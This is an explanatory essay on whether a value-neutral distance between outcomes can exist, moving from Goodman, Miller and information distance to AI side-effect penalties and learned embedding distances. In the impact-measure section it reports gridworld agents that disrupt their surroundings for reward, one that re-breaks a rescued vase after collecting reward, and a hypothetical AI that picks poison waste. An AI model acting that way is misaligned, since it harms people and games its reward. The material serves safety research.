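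Goodman also imagines that he is thirsty and has three glasses. The first holds water, the second hydrochloric acid, and the third water turned bright red by vegetable dye. The first two liquids are colourless and look most alike, so a metric based on colour puts the water next to the acid, even though their utilities are very different for anyone about to drink.

Even simple qualities such as pitch pose a problem for a value-neutral metric. Pitches seem to lie on a line, ordered by frequency, but Goodman asks whether middle C is more like the D beside it or the C an octave above.

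Nelson Goodman compares similarity with motion. "It moves" is incomplete until someone gives a frame of reference. "They are similar" is also incomplete, but once someone adds the respect in which they are similar, the word "similar" becomes unnecessary, because the statement now just means that both things have a certain property. I think this is too harsh as an objection to metrics in general, since a metric combines many respects and a single shared property doesn't, but it seems right as an objection to neutral metrics. One can hold the context fixed and write down good weights for the pilot, but those weights will reflect what matters to the pilot.

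### Miller's weather

In a 1970s debate about what makes one false theory closer to the truth than another, the philosopher David Miller attacked the idea that we can avoid weights by choosing a few basic features and counting each one equally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001, last revised 2022) works through his example. Weather is hot or cold, rainy or dry, and windy or still, and the distance between two kinds of weather is the number of features on which they differ.

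We can call weather Minnesotan if it is either both hot and rainy or neither, and Arizonan if it is either both hot and windy or neither. Anyone who knows whether the weather is hot, whether it is Minnesotan and whether it is Arizonan can work out whether it is rainy and whether it is windy, so "hot", "Minnesotan" and "Arizonan" describe the same eight possibilities as "hot", "rainy" and "windy". Suppose the weather is in fact hot, rainy and windy.

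| Theory, in the first vocabulary | Errors | The same theory, in the second vocabulary | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot, rainy, windy (the truth) | 0 | Hot, Minnesotan, Arizonan | 0 |
| Cold, rainy, windy | 1 | Cold, not Minnesotan, not Arizonan | 3 |
| Cold, dry, windy | 2 | Cold, Minnesotan, not Arizonan | 2 |
| Cold, dry, still | 3 | Cold, Minnesotan, Arizonan | 1 |

The theories that were closest to the truth and farthest from it have now swapped places. The old words can be defined from the new ones just as easily, since weather is rainy exactly when it is both hot and Minnesotan or neither. So it doesn't help to object that the new words are artificial compounds of the old ones.

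The vocabularies also suit different people. Suppose the true weather is hot, rainy and windy, and a walker loses 1 unit for each of the three. The forecast "cold, rainy, windy" understates the walker's loss by 1 unit, and "cold, dry, still" understates it by 3, so the first vocabulary has the distances right. A grower has two crops. One does well exactly when heat and rain are both present or both absent, and the other does well exactly when the same is true of heat and wind. Both crops do well in the true weather. "Cold, rainy, windy" predicts that both fail, while "cold, dry, still" correctly predicts that both do well. The grower should count errors in the second vocabulary, where the Lipschitz constant for the number of successful crops is 1 instead of 2. The constant for the walker's loss is 1 in the first vocabulary and 3 in the second.

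Miller's trick does not affect the discrete metric, which puts all three false theories at distance 1 from the truth in both vocabularies. Using this metric means giving up the idea that one complete but false description of the weather can be closer to the truth than another.

Watanabe (1986), in *Epistemological Relativity*, groups the ugly duckling theorem with Goodman's "grue", a word for things that are green if examined before a certain date and blue otherwise, and announces a general theorem that covers both. Titelbaum (2010), in *Not Enough There There*, argues that the problem affects any account of how to draw conclusions from evidence, because propositions about the evidence don't contain enough information to favour some conclusions over others. Similarly, a bare list of outcomes doesn't contain enough information to put one outcome nearer than another, so the distances have to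 come from somewhere else.

One reply to Miller, from the philosopher Pavel Tichý, denies that the two vocabularies describe the same possibilities. On this view, what makes something the possibility it is depends partly on which possibilities are near it. In the first vocabulary, "cold, rainy, windy" is one step from the truth, and in the second its supposed translation is three steps away, so they can't be the same possibility. The two distances then don't contradict each other, because they are between different things.

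The encyclopedia entry calls this reply unsatisfying, because two groups of researchers could study the same weather and gather the same evidence, yet one could end up close to the truth and the other far from it, with no basis for judging which is doing better. The reply is even odder for someone choosing a ground metric, since the same rain falls on the walker and the grower. And if distances are part of what an outcome is, then choosing the outcomes includes choosing the metric, so the question of neutrality now applies to the choice of outcomes.

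### Natural properties

The main reply to Goodman, Watanabe and Miller is that some properties are more basic than others, whatever anyone's interests or language. David Lewis defended this view in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983). He agreed that properties in the ordinary, abundant sense can't explain resemblance, since any two things share infinitely many of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to David Lewis’s Metaphysics* quotes him as writing, "Properties carve reality at the joints—and everywhere else as well." He proposed instead that a small minority of properties are natural, and that things resemble each other by sharing those.

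Lewis introduced natural properties to explain laws of nature and causation as well as similarity, arguing that abundant properties were inadequate for all three. This is the best reason to think that a metric built on natural properties could be preference-free. If the laws of physics can't be stated without mass and charge, then those properties count as natural regardless of what anyone wants. The philosopher David Armstrong likewise left it to developed science to find out which properties are genuine. On this view "hot" is presumably a better candidate than "Minnesotan", and Miller's second vocabulary is the wrong one for measuring distance.

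The first objection is that we may not know which properties are natural, and then we can't estimate distances. Suppose we learn only that it is raining. In the first vocabulary, "cold, rainy, windy" is then certain to be closer to the truth than "cold, dry, windy", because the two differ only on rain. In the second vocabulary this isn't certain, because the order reverses if the weather is also hot and windy. The encyclopedia entry suggests that evidence about which properties enter into causal relations, for instance, could help here too. We could then average over the candidate vocabularies, weighting each by its probability. Britton, in *The problem of verisimilitude and counting partially identical properties*, holds that an answer to Miller can't be purely epistemic and needs a substantive metaphysical account of when properties are identical.

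Another objection is that natural properties are hard to pin down without absurd results. Armstrong accepted conjunctive properties that something actually has, such as being red and square, but no disjunctive ones. Blumson, following John Bacon, shows that this leaves each thing with at most one property. If something is red and square, and both are genuine properties, then "red and square" is also a property. But being red is logically equivalent to being "red, or red and square", which is a disjunction. Since there are no disjunctive properties, the two disjuncts must be the same property, so "red" is "red and square". By the same argument, "square" is also "red and square", so "red" is "square". If each thing has only one property, two different things never share any, and everything is equally unlike everything else.

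This is why Blumson prefers to keep all the properties and weight them by naturalness or importance. Even if red, orange, yellow and purple each count equally, "red or orange" should count for more than "yellow or purple", because red things and orange things are alike in colour. So the weights must already reflect which colours are close, which is much of what a distance was supposed to measure. Blumson leaves open whether the weights are objective, as Lewis thought, or subjective, as Goodman did.

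Some philosophers doubt that we need natural properties. In *No Work For a Theory of Universals*, Eddon and Meacham compare versions of Lewis's account of laws, on which the laws are the truths in the best summary of the world. They then propose changing his other accounts so that none relies on perfectly natural properties. If they are right, the independent case for natural properties is much weaker, and a metric built on them looks more like a choice.

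Even if Lewis was right, the metric would be preference-free but would still serve some people's values better than others'. A valid will and one with a forged signature may differ by only a few strokes of ink, which is a small difference in fundamental physical properties. The heirs' utilities would therefore have enormous Lipschitz constants, and the metric would give them a weak guarantee, while someone who cared only about the amount of ink on the page would get an excellent one. A metric that tracks fundamental properties can be a poor guide to what matters because people often care about differences that aren't fundamental.

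### Information distance

Instead of picking one vocabulary, one could allow every vocabulary that a computer can use. Bennett, Gács and colleagues (2010), in *Information Distance*, treat outcomes as strings of 0s and 1s, which can encode a picture or any other finite description. Write K(y|x) for the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs y when given x. The information distance is

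E(x, y) = the larger of K(x|y) and K(y|x).

They prove that, up to a small logarithmic error, this is also the length of the shortest single program that converts x into y and y into x. For example, two unrelated random strings of n bits are about n apart, and one program of about that length converts each into the other. The program contains a string marking the positions where x and y differ, and it flips the bits there.

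A photograph and its negative are as far apart as possible in Hamming distance, which counts the positions where two strings differ, because every pixel differs. The information distance between them is tiny, because the short program "flip every bit" turns one into the other. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel also takes a short program but can change many pixels.

Bennett and colleagues want to compare E with every reasonable distance, so they define a class of admissible ones. An admissible distance D is a metric that a computer can approximate from above, by finding more and more similarities as it runs. It also has to satisfy, for every x,

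Σ 2^(−D(x, y)) ≤ 1, summing over all y other than x.

This limits a string to roughly 2ᵈ neighbours at distance d. It also rules out the discrete metric, which they exclude explicitly. If all strings were 1 apart, each would contribute ½ to the sum, which would be infinite because there are infinitely many strings. Hamming distance has to be stretched to qualify, since a string of a million bits has a million neighbours at distance 1.

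Their theorem says that for every admissible D there is a constant c such that E(x, y) ≤ D(x, y) + c for all x and y. The condition on the sum leaves enough room to give each y its own code of about D(x, y) bits, so that no code is the beginning of another. A program that converts x into y then needs only that code and instructions for decoding it. The length of the instructions is c, which depends on D but not on x or y. So if two pictures are close under any admissible distance, they are close under E, and in this sense E is universal. Vitanyi (2012), in *Information Distance*, a later survey with the same main title, says that a version adjusted for the size of the objects measures similarity by whichever shared feature is dominant. Nobody can compute K exactly, but Vitanyi notes that ordinary file compressors can approximate it.

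Information distance is a better candidate for a value-neutral metric than most. Its definition includes no preferences, and relabelling the outcomes changes it by at most a constant, provided a computer can carry out and reverse the relabelling. Switching between Miller's two vocabularies therefore changes the distances by no more than the length of a short translation program.

However, the constant matters a great deal when there are few outcomes. Given any universal machine, we can build another that reads the first bit of each program. If the bit is 0, the new machine swaps the descriptions of the safe kitchen and the kitchen with the gas on. If it is 1, the machine runs the rest of the program as the old one would. The new machine is also universal, and every other program is one bit longer, but the two kitchens are now 1 bit apart. The theorem holds for both machines, so it gives the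 owner no basis for choosing between them.

The bigger problem is that E is minimal. *The Generalized Universal Law of Generalization*, a work on the psychology of similarity, argues that a minimal distance is a good null hypothesis because it makes the least commitment to any particular similarity metric. That is sensible if the aim is to avoid missing a similarity, but the distance between two outcomes also limits how much their utilities can differ, so a smaller distance protects fewer utilities. If one metric is never larger than another, every utility that is 1-Lipschitz under the smaller is also 1-Lipschitz under the larger, and the converse usually fails. So, apart from the constants, information distance protects only the utilities that every admissible distance protects, which makes it the strongest claim in its class about what people value.

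Suppose a register records each person as 1 for alive or 0 for dead, and everyone is alive. Information distance is based on the length of the shortest program that turns one register into another. A program that flips every bit turns this register into the one where everyone is dead, and its length doesn't grow with the population. Recording the death of one person picked at random from a million takes a similar instruction plus about 20 bits to identify the person. So, for a large enough population, the death of everyone is nearer to the present under information distance than the death of one arbitrary person. A value function that counts the people alive has a Lipschitz constant of 1 under Hamming distance, but under information distance no constant works for populations of every size.

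Information distance also ignores computing time, as Bennett and colleagues stress. If a thief encrypts a hospital's files with a 256-bit key and throws the key away, the encrypted files are still only about 256 bits, plus a constant, from the originals, though the doctors would not consider them close.

*Similarity as Thermodynamic Work* (Imafuku, 2025) puts information distance and Watanabe's ugly duckling theorem at opposite ends of one scale. It treats each predicate as a program that outputs a set of objects, and gives shorter programs more weight, with a parameter modelled on temperature controlling how much more. At low temperature only the shortest program matters, and the result is information distance. At high temperature all programs count almost equally, and every pair of objects becomes equally similar, as in the theorem. Brevity is therefore another way to weight properties.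 This weighting doesn't depend on anyone's wishes, but nobody has shown that the properties with short descriptions are the ones people care about.

### What the parties could agree to

The table judges five kinds of metric by each sense of neutrality.

| Metric | Invariant | Preference-free | Even-handed | Agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete | Yes | Yes, given a list of outcomes | Yes, if all utilities have the same range | For guarantees, but not for choosing models |
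| Equal count of chosen features | No | Only if the choice of features is | No | Only among people who care about those features |
| Natural properties | No | Yes, if there are any | No | Unlikely |
| Information distance | Nearly, for computable relabellings | Yes | No | Unlikely |
| Largest utility gap of any party | No | No | For the parties, at most | Yes, if they settle on units |

Everyone can accept the discrete metric as a guarantee, since its bound holds whatever a person's utility, but it can be a poor way to choose between models. Suppose the kitchen's owner uses it to choose between the two earlier models. The one that misses the gas is at distance 0.05 from the truth, and the one that is wrong about the furniture is at distance 1. The owner would pick the first, as with the physical distance, and lose more utility. The metric treats all possible utilities alike, so it doesn't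 reliably lead to good choices for a particular person.

The parties could instead use the metric built from the largest utility gap that any of them assigns, which depends on their preferences but protects them all. Ana cares only about the food, and Ben cares only about the music. Suppose the food and music will both be good, but one model gives a 0.2 chance of bad food and another gives a 0.3 chance of bad music. If Ana and Ben each put the gap between good and bad at 1, the first model is 0.2 from the truth and the second is 0.3, so they choose the first, whose error affects only Ana.

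Now Ana doubles all her utilities. Her preferences are the same, but the distance between good and bad food is now 2. The first model is now 0.4 from the truth, so they choose the second. To prevent this, Ana and Ben could agree that everyone's utility must run from 0 to 1. This rule is simple and treats them symmetrically, but it gives someone who barely cares how the evening goes as much weight as someone whose whole year depends on it. If they want the second person to count for more, they need a way to compare how much things matter to different people, and they can't get that from the outcomes or from each person's own preferences.

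## Did work on AI side effects find a neutral distance between world states?

Ana and Ben could tell each other what they cared about, but designers of AI agents often want a distance because nobody can yet write down what people value. A designer can reward a robot for carrying a box across a room but can't list everything it should leave alone on the way. If the robot gets no reward for leaving a vase intact, it has no reason to walk around it. Dario Amodei and colleagues described this problem in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), warning that an agent might cause "major disruptions of the broader environment" for a tiny advantage at its task (quoted in Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, 2019).

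One remedy is an impact penalty, which the designer subtracts from the agent's reward:

total reward = task reward − β · d(current state, baseline state).

In a side-effect penalty, the baseline is the state the world would otherwise be in, d is a distance between world states, and β sets the penalty's weight. If designers could define d without referring to values, they could limit the harm a badly specified agent does before anyone knew how to specify values.

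### Measuring change directly

The simplest version compares the two states directly. This can go wrong, as in the kitchen example, where physical distance treats turning on the gas as a tiny change. The comparison also counts too much. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2015) points out that everything an AI does or doesn't do rearranges particles, and that the differences grow with time. The paper aims to rule out important impact, such as the AI eliminating all humans, rather than changes that matter little, such as the atoms of the US president ending up slightly to the left.

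Their baseline is the world in which nobody ever turned the AI on. (They imagine that the switch-on signal has a tiny chance of failing, so that this world has some probability.) They then describe each world by millions or billions of varied facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the rotational speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Worlds that agree on all of these facts form one cell. The penalty is

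R = the largest value, over all cells, of |P(cell, if the AI is on) − P(cell, if the AI is off)|.

The hope is that an AI can't gain great power without disturbing some of the variables. But Armstrong and Levinstein write that the variables must be "well-chosen", and choosing them takes judgement. For instance, the list can't include the AI's own electricity use, because that would reveal that the AI was on. Taking the largest difference can also make R tiny when there are many cells, even if the two forecasts share no possible future. Suppose the future is equally likely to fall in any of a million cells without the AI, and in any of a million different cells with it. No cell's probability changes by more than one in a million, so R is 0.000001, while the total variation distance is 1. Armstrong and Levinstein offer the largest-difference formula only as one option.

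Another of their options is the largest change in expected utility over a big set of utility functions. This is an integral probability metric, and the set is a list of protected utilities. They suggest that the set should more or less represent "everything humans may really care about", so this measure explicitly depends on human values. A third option compares the general shape of the two distributions, such as their means and peaks. They acknowledge that this comparison depends on the underlying metric on worlds, and hope that many natural metrics would give similar answers.

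In *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) give a reason to doubt that a neutral distance exists. Suppose an AI's actions slightly unbalance the Earth, so that in a billion years the planets' orbits shift noticeably. Measured by displaced mass, killing every human would be a trivial change by comparison. Describing the world by its large objects instead of its atoms makes the problem worse, because planets are the largest objects. They conclude that a measure of impact has to specify what is relevant to humans.

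*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, by Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, gives an example of the same problem on a smaller scale. An AI runs a chemical plant and can choose between reactions with different by-products. If the penalty counts kilograms of waste, the AI will prefer one kilogram of poison to ten kilograms of water.

### Counting lost options

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, compare what the agent can still bring about instead of what the world looks like. Let R(x; s) be 1 if the agent can get from state x to state s, and 0 if it can't. (A discounted version gives less credit the more steps it takes.) Their distance, relative reachability, is

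d(current; baseline) = the average over all states s of max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0).

Suppose a room contains two vases, each intact or broken, so there are four states. From the state with both intact, the agent can reach all four. If it breaks one vase, it can reach only two, so the distance from the intact state is 1/2. If it breaks both, it can reach only one, so the distance is 3/4. The distance is a quasimetric because it is not symmetric, and if the baseline has a broken vase, the same room with that vase intact is at distance zero.

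Krakovna and colleagues wanted a measure that responds to the size of the damage. A penalty for being unable to return to the baseline is the same for one broken vase as for a hundred. Relative reachability does only slightly better. If k vases are broken, the agent can reach a fraction 1/2ᵏ of the states, so the distance is 1 − 1/2ᵏ. The first vase adds 0.5 to the distance, the second 0.25 and the tenth about 0.001, so the penalty for breaking a hundred vases is just under twice the penalty for breaking one.

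These numbers come from weighting every state equally, so they depend on which states are listed. If the agent can put the first vase in any of nine places and the second in only one, there are 20 states, including those with broken vases. Breaking the first vase removes 18 of them and breaking the second removes 10, so the distances are 0.9 and 0.5, even though nobody has specified that the first vase is more valuable. Krakovna and colleagues note that people often value reaching some states much more than others, and suggest giving each state a weight, perhaps learned from human feedback.

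A ground metric is also needed when there are too many states for an agent to reach any one exactly. The agent then gets credit for reaching a similar state, equal to e^(−δ), where δ is the distance between the two states. A state at distance 0 earns full credit and one at distance 1 earns 0.37. Because the credit depends on δ, somebody has to supply it.

The undiscounted measure puts all three kitchens at distance zero from one another, because the agent can turn the gas off again and put the furniture back. It would penalise the gas only if the agent predicted an explosion.

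Krakovna and colleagues tested their measure, relative reachability, in gridworlds, which are small simulated rooms made of squares. They trained each agent for 10,000 episodes and averaged the results over 20 runs. In the Box world, a box blocks the way to the goal, and the shortest route pushes it permanently into a corner. An agent with no penalty took that route, and so did an agent penalized for being unable to return to the start. Every push in that layout is irreversible, so the second agent's penalty was at its maximum whichever route it took. Agents penalized using relative reachability took the longer route and scored near the optimum.

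The other worlds tested the baseline. In the Sushi world, a dish moves along a conveyor belt towards a person who will eat it. With the starting state as the baseline, the relative-reachability agent took the dish off the belt, because the starting options would have become unreachable once the person ate it. Comparing with a world in which the agent had never acted removed this incentive. But in the Vase world, where the agent's task was to rescue a vase from the belt, that baseline led some agents to collect the reward and then put the vase back on the belt to be smashed. Comparing with what would happen if the agent skipped only its latest action avoided both problems.

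The experiments also used the designer's values to choose β. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight settings from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one that scored best on a hidden performance measure, which represented the designer's true preferences. This is a reasonable way to find out what a penalty can do, but a designer who couldn't state those preferences couldn't tune β this way.

### Preserving the ability to pursue other goals

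Turner and colleagues replace the list of states with a list of goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions besides its task. For each one, it estimates the most reward it could collect from now on if it pursued that goal. The penalty for an action is

the sum, over all auxiliary goals, of |attainable reward after the action − attainable reward after doing nothing|,

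divided by a scale factor. This resembles the metric built from several people's utilities, with the sum of the gaps in place of the largest gap. A small penalty before scaling guarantees that no listed goal has become much easier or harder, but guarantees nothing about goals that aren't on the list.

Surprisingly, the auxiliary goals could be random. Turner and colleagues tested the method in five gridworlds, with a reward of 1 for finishing the task and a hidden penalty of 2 for the side effect. They created each auxiliary goal by giving every state a random reward between 0 and 1. The full method, which planned ahead with a perfect model of the world, achieved the best outcome in all five gridworlds. An ordinary agent did so in two, and relative reachability in three. Turner and colleagues attributed relative reachability's failures to its baseline and to penalising only losses, and expected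 it to pass all five if it used their choices for both. They used 30 auxiliary goals by default, but five were enough in a test with a simpler version of the method.

Their explanation is that the ability to pursue one goal correlates with the ability to pursue others. Breaking expensive equipment hinders most plans for a factory, including the unknown correct one. This is plausible, but the correlation is easier to get in gridworlds. They contain little besides the agent, a wall and a crate, so almost any random goal involves the position of the crate. The designers had already left out the details nobody cares about. If they had included every speck of dust, most random goals would concern dust.

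β needed some judgement too. Finishing an episode ends the agent's ability to pursue anything else, so the scaled penalty for reaching the goal was 1. With a reward of 1 for the task, an agent with β above 1 never finished it.

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) later tried the method in SafeLife, a set of larger, randomly generated worlds based on Conway's Game of Life. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* reports that preserving the agent's ability to achieve a single random goal let it complete its task and avoid many side effects. That goal was defined on features learned by a neural network, so the network's training determined which differences between states could count.

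Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues gave the idea a firmer basis in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*. They argue that side effects matter because somebody may later want the agent to do something else in the same environment. Their agent earns extra reward for staying able to complete a possible future task, where each task is to reach one particular state and all states are equally likely. In deterministic worlds, this gives the same incentives as relative reachability. They set β, the weight on the extra reward, to the largest value that still let the agent do its current task, so they didn't need a hidden score to choose it. The table gives the average number of unwanted acts per episode. In the Sokoban worlds, the agent collects coins and can trap boxes on the way.

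| Extra reward | Sushi (interference) | Vase | Box | Sokoban, 2 boxes | Sokoban, 3 boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Ability to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no baseline, exact | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Out of memory |
| Future tasks with baseline, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Out of memory |
| Future tasks with baseline, neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

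The exact method performed perfectly where it could run, but the neural approximation got worse as the worlds grew. Treating all states as equally likely is still a way of weighting them, and Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning the distribution of future tasks from human feedback instead.

### Neutral, safe and useful

While developing his method, Turner listed requirements for impact measures, one of which was that the measure be value-agnostic. He argued that impact measures are most useful if attempts to teach an AI human values fail, and that a measure that relied on learned values would then fail too.

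AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argued that no impact measure can be objective (independent of human values), safe (it prevents every catastrophic plan) and useful (the AI can still do what we want) all at once. He said he hadn't proved this and that his argument wasn't strong enough to convince everyone.

Meeting only two of the three conditions isn't enough. Suppose an agent can earn at most 1 from its task and nothing from inaction, and every plan other than inaction has a penalty of 2. The agent will do nothing, so the measure is safe, and its definition doesn't mention values. It also meets nearly all of Turner's requirements, which is why Shah thought the list should also require that the AI be able to do things.

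Something close to Shah's claim has a proof if neutrality is taken in its strictest sense, invariance under relabelling. All outcomes other than the baseline are then equally far from it, so when the result of each action is certain, every change gets the same penalty. The agent does nothing if the penalty is too high, and otherwise does exactly what it would have done without one. No such proof exists for measures that are only preference-free, such as relative reachability with equal weights.

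Turner replied that a claim about every possible measure needs a lot of support, because it is easy to confuse "this can't be done" with "I don't see how to do it". He also asked for an example of a catastrophe with a small objective impact, and said he had yet to see one. Shah couldn't offer a decisive case. He tentatively suggested designing a robot to care for elderly people as a task that the method would either block or allow only if it also allowed something catastrophic.

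They also discussed how values could enter without anyone specifying them. If people would switch the agent off after a bad act, that act destroys its ability to pursue every auxiliary goal, so the penalty is large. Shah liked this feature, but pointed out that the more the method relies on it, the less value-agnostic the method is. Turner later withdrew the whole list as a way of grading impact measures.

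### Asking for less than a full utility

Krakovna, whose measures came closest to the neutral ideal, thinks Shah is probably right. On AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, she described Armstrong's example of a robot that knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool. The spill matters only if the water is special in some way, and the robot can't tell whether it matters without knowing something about human preferences. She wasn't sure she liked the example, but she agreed with the general point. She said preferences can enter through the way the measure represents the world or through the weights on different options.

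She thinks impact measures can still be useful, as long as they need less information about preferences than a full account of human values would. Armstrong takes the same view, because people with very different values can agree on what counts as a small effect. Two heirs may disagree about whether a portrait is valuable and still agree that burning it is a bigger change than dusting it. A distance doesn't specify whether a change is good or bad, so it requires less information about preferences than a utility function does.

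A penalty that ignores whether a change is good or bad can discourage desirable changes, as Krakovna and colleagues note. Krakovna was also unsure whether learning a distance would be easier than learning values in general, but she suggested that an explicit penalty for impact might make the agent's reward easier to interpret.

Work from 2026 has largely stopped looking for a neutral distance. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) keeps Turner's formula but replaces the auxiliary goals with scores from overseers, which can be smaller AI models or any other way of rating an action. The penalty adds up how much each overseer's score for an action differs from its score for a safe default action. The weight on the penalty rises after each bad outcome and falls slightly after each safe one, which keeps the long-run rate of bad outcomes near a chosen target.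 In tests on software tasks and text-based games, the rates closely matched the targets.

This method uses human values twice, in the overseers and in the target, because someone has to decide which outcomes are bad. Its guarantee also relies on a version of Shah's trivial measure, since the agent always takes the default action when the weight is high enough. Here, though, the weight falls again when things go well.

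Others ask people directly. In *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026), people compare two AI agents' attempts to repair damage on a computer, partly by how well each attempt avoids new harms, such as downtime or legal risks.

### When the answer is "find the right distance"

In 2019, AI safety researchers debated a more general version of the worry about impact measures. One argued, with medium confidence, that reducing a philosophical problem to finding the right distance often makes no progress, because the right distance probably depends on values and is therefore as hard to find as the original problem is to solve.

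The argument drew on a failed attempt to define when two algorithms are similar, which a small group had turned into a question about proofs. They tried counting two proofs as similar if a chain of minor edits connects them and the proof stays valid after each edit. But suppose a long proof and a one-line proof have nothing in common. Adding the line to the end of the long proof is a minor edit, and one can then delete the long proof bit by bit, leaving a valid proof at every step. The two therefore count as similar. Adding up the edits to get a distance would keep them apart, but it would also put the long proof far from a copy of itself with every variable renamed.

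One commenter objected that learned distances, such as those between photographs of faces, already work well in practice, so the lesson might be that writing a distance by hand is hard. Another thought that specifying a good distance isn't much easier than specifying a good objective, and that learning good representations is an open problem.

The argument's author accepted that learned distances solve some practical problems, and narrowed the claim to distances that someone has to specify in full. These are harder to write down than most formal definitions, but this is easy to miss because naming the distance feels like progress. The narrower claim applies mostly to theoretical work on how agents reason, but also to proofs that an image classifier is robust.

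## Do distances learned by neural networks track what people value?

Learned distances are attractive because nobody has to write a formula for similarity. In face recognition, engineers train a network on photographs labelled with names until photographs of the same person come out close together. The resulting distance doesn't depend on lighting or haircuts, because a person's name doesn't. Networks trained for other purposes also contain distances, which people use to compare images, search text and compute rewards for robots. Whether such a distance reflects what someone cares about depends mostly on which differences the network had to detect to do well in training.

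### Reading a distance off a network

A trained network turns an image or a text into an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. We can treat two embeddings as points and measure the Euclidean distance between them. More often, people treat them as arrows from the origin and use cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the arrows. The similarity is 1 if the arrows point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Cosine distance is 1 minus the similarity.

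Cosine distance isn't a metric, because a detour can be shorter than the direct route. For three vectors at 0, 45 and 90 degrees, each 45-degree step has a cosine distance of 0.29, but the two outer vectors are 1 apart. Scaling every vector to length 1 and measuring the straight line between the tips fixes this and ranks all pairs in the same order. The result is still only a pseudometric on images, because two different images can have the same embedding.

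The training objective determines which differences between inputs shrink in a network's learned distances. Training a classifier on labels doesn't require it to separate two images of dogs, even if one dog is asleep and the other is dead. In training with augmentations, engineers crop, blur or recolour each image and train the network to give all the altered copies nearly the same embedding. CLIP, which OpenAI trained on images paired with captions, places images and texts in one space. Its training reduces the cosine distance between an image and its own caption and increases the distance to other captions (*DriveVLM-RL*, 2026). Differences that people rarely mention in captions therefore have little effect on these distances. Models that learn by predicting words from the words around them give similar embeddings to words that appear in similar contexts.

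### Red and green tomatoes

Suppose tomatoes are round or plum-shaped and red or green, with all four kinds equally common. The embedding of a tomato is the pair (a·s, b·c), where s is its shape (0 or 1) and c is its colour (0 or 1). Training chooses the weights a and b subject to a² + b² = 1.

To make the network ignore colour, an engineer takes two copies of each picture and recolours each copy red or green at random. Training minimises the average squared distance between two copies of the same tomato, minus the same average for copies of two tomatoes picked at random. Copies of the same tomato share a shape but differ in colour half the time, so the first average is b²/2. Two random tomatoes differ in shape half the time and in colour half the time, so the second average is a²/2 + b²/2. The difference is −a²/2, which is lowest when a = 1 and b = 0.

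Because the engineer randomised colour during training, the network puts the red and green versions of a round tomato at distance zero. A cook values a ripe red tomato at 10 and a green one at 0, so the cook's value function has no finite Lipschitz constant under this metric. If a model predicts a crate of red tomatoes and the crate turns out to be green, the Wasserstein-1 distance between forecast and truth is 0, but the cook loses 10 per tomato. The same metric works very well for a seed dealer who cares only about variety, and therefore shape. Randomising shape instead of colour would have made the metric good for the cook and useless for the dealer.

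Real training usually shrinks a difference without erasing it. If b were 0.01, the cook's constant would be 1000, and somebody who knew that colour mattered could fix the metric by multiplying the second number by 100. If b is exactly 0, the colour can't be recovered from the embedding.

### Distances that match human eyesight

Learned distances agree with people about what looks alike much better than pixel distances do. For *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (2018), Zhang, Isola and colleagues showed people a small image patch with two distorted versions of it and asked which version was closer to the original. They collected 484,000 judgements of this and related kinds. To get a distance from a network, they ran two patches through it, rescaled the activity at each position to a standard length, and added up the squared differences across several layers.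 Their tuned version, LPIPS, also learns a weight for each channel of the network.

Each distance's score is how often it agreed with a randomly chosen person, so guessing would score 50%. Euclidean pixel distance scored 63.2%, and three networks trained only to name objects scored between 67.0% and 68.9%. People agreed with each other 73.9% of the time, so the networks closed roughly a third to a half of the gap between pixel distance and people. Networks trained to solve jigsaw puzzles or fill in missing colours did about as well as the networks trained to name objects, but untrained networks did little better than the pixel measures.

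Small patches leave out pose and layout. *DreamSim* (Fu, Tamir and colleagues, 2023) used an image generator to make 100,000 sets of whole images, each with a reference and two variations. It kept the roughly 20,000 sets on which at least six people had agreed unanimously about which variation was closer to the reference. The tuned metric predicted their choice 96.16% of the time, compared with about 90% for DINO, one of the best untuned networks. Both figures are high, but they cover only cases where people already agreed.

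People disagree more about similarity when they have different aspects in mind. Zhang and colleagues asked whether a red circle is more like a red square or a blue circle. The answer depends on whether colour or shape matters, as it did for the cook and the dealer. In *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity*, Wang, Nitzan and colleagues (2026) collected about a million judgements by asking people to pick the odd one out of three images by a named aspect, such as lighting or pose. The table gives the chance that a randomly chosen person agrees with each method on new images.

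| Method | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 33.3% |
| LPIPS | 46.2% |
| DreamSim | 50.5% |
| Best general-purpose model (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 58.4% |
| Model tuned on the new judgements | 64.7% |
| Another person | 67.5% |

LPIPS and DreamSim were at a disadvantage because their distances stay the same whichever aspect the question names. The tuned model nearly matched people because each question specified which aspect mattered. It still had trouble separating aspects. When asked to compare only the number of objects, it rated a pair of ducks as closer to another pair of ducks than to pairs of other things. *CLPIPS* (2026) similarly criticises LPIPS for approximating average perception and not accounting for whether a particular user cares more about colour or composition.

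### Teaching a network human categories

In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024, published in *Nature* in 2025), Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues changed the distances inside existing vision models. They first fitted a "teacher" model to people's odd-one-out choices among photographs of objects. The teacher reached 61.7% accuracy, where people's disagreement with one another limits accuracy to 66.67%. They then used the teacher to label a much larger set of image triplets and fine-tuned other models on those labels.

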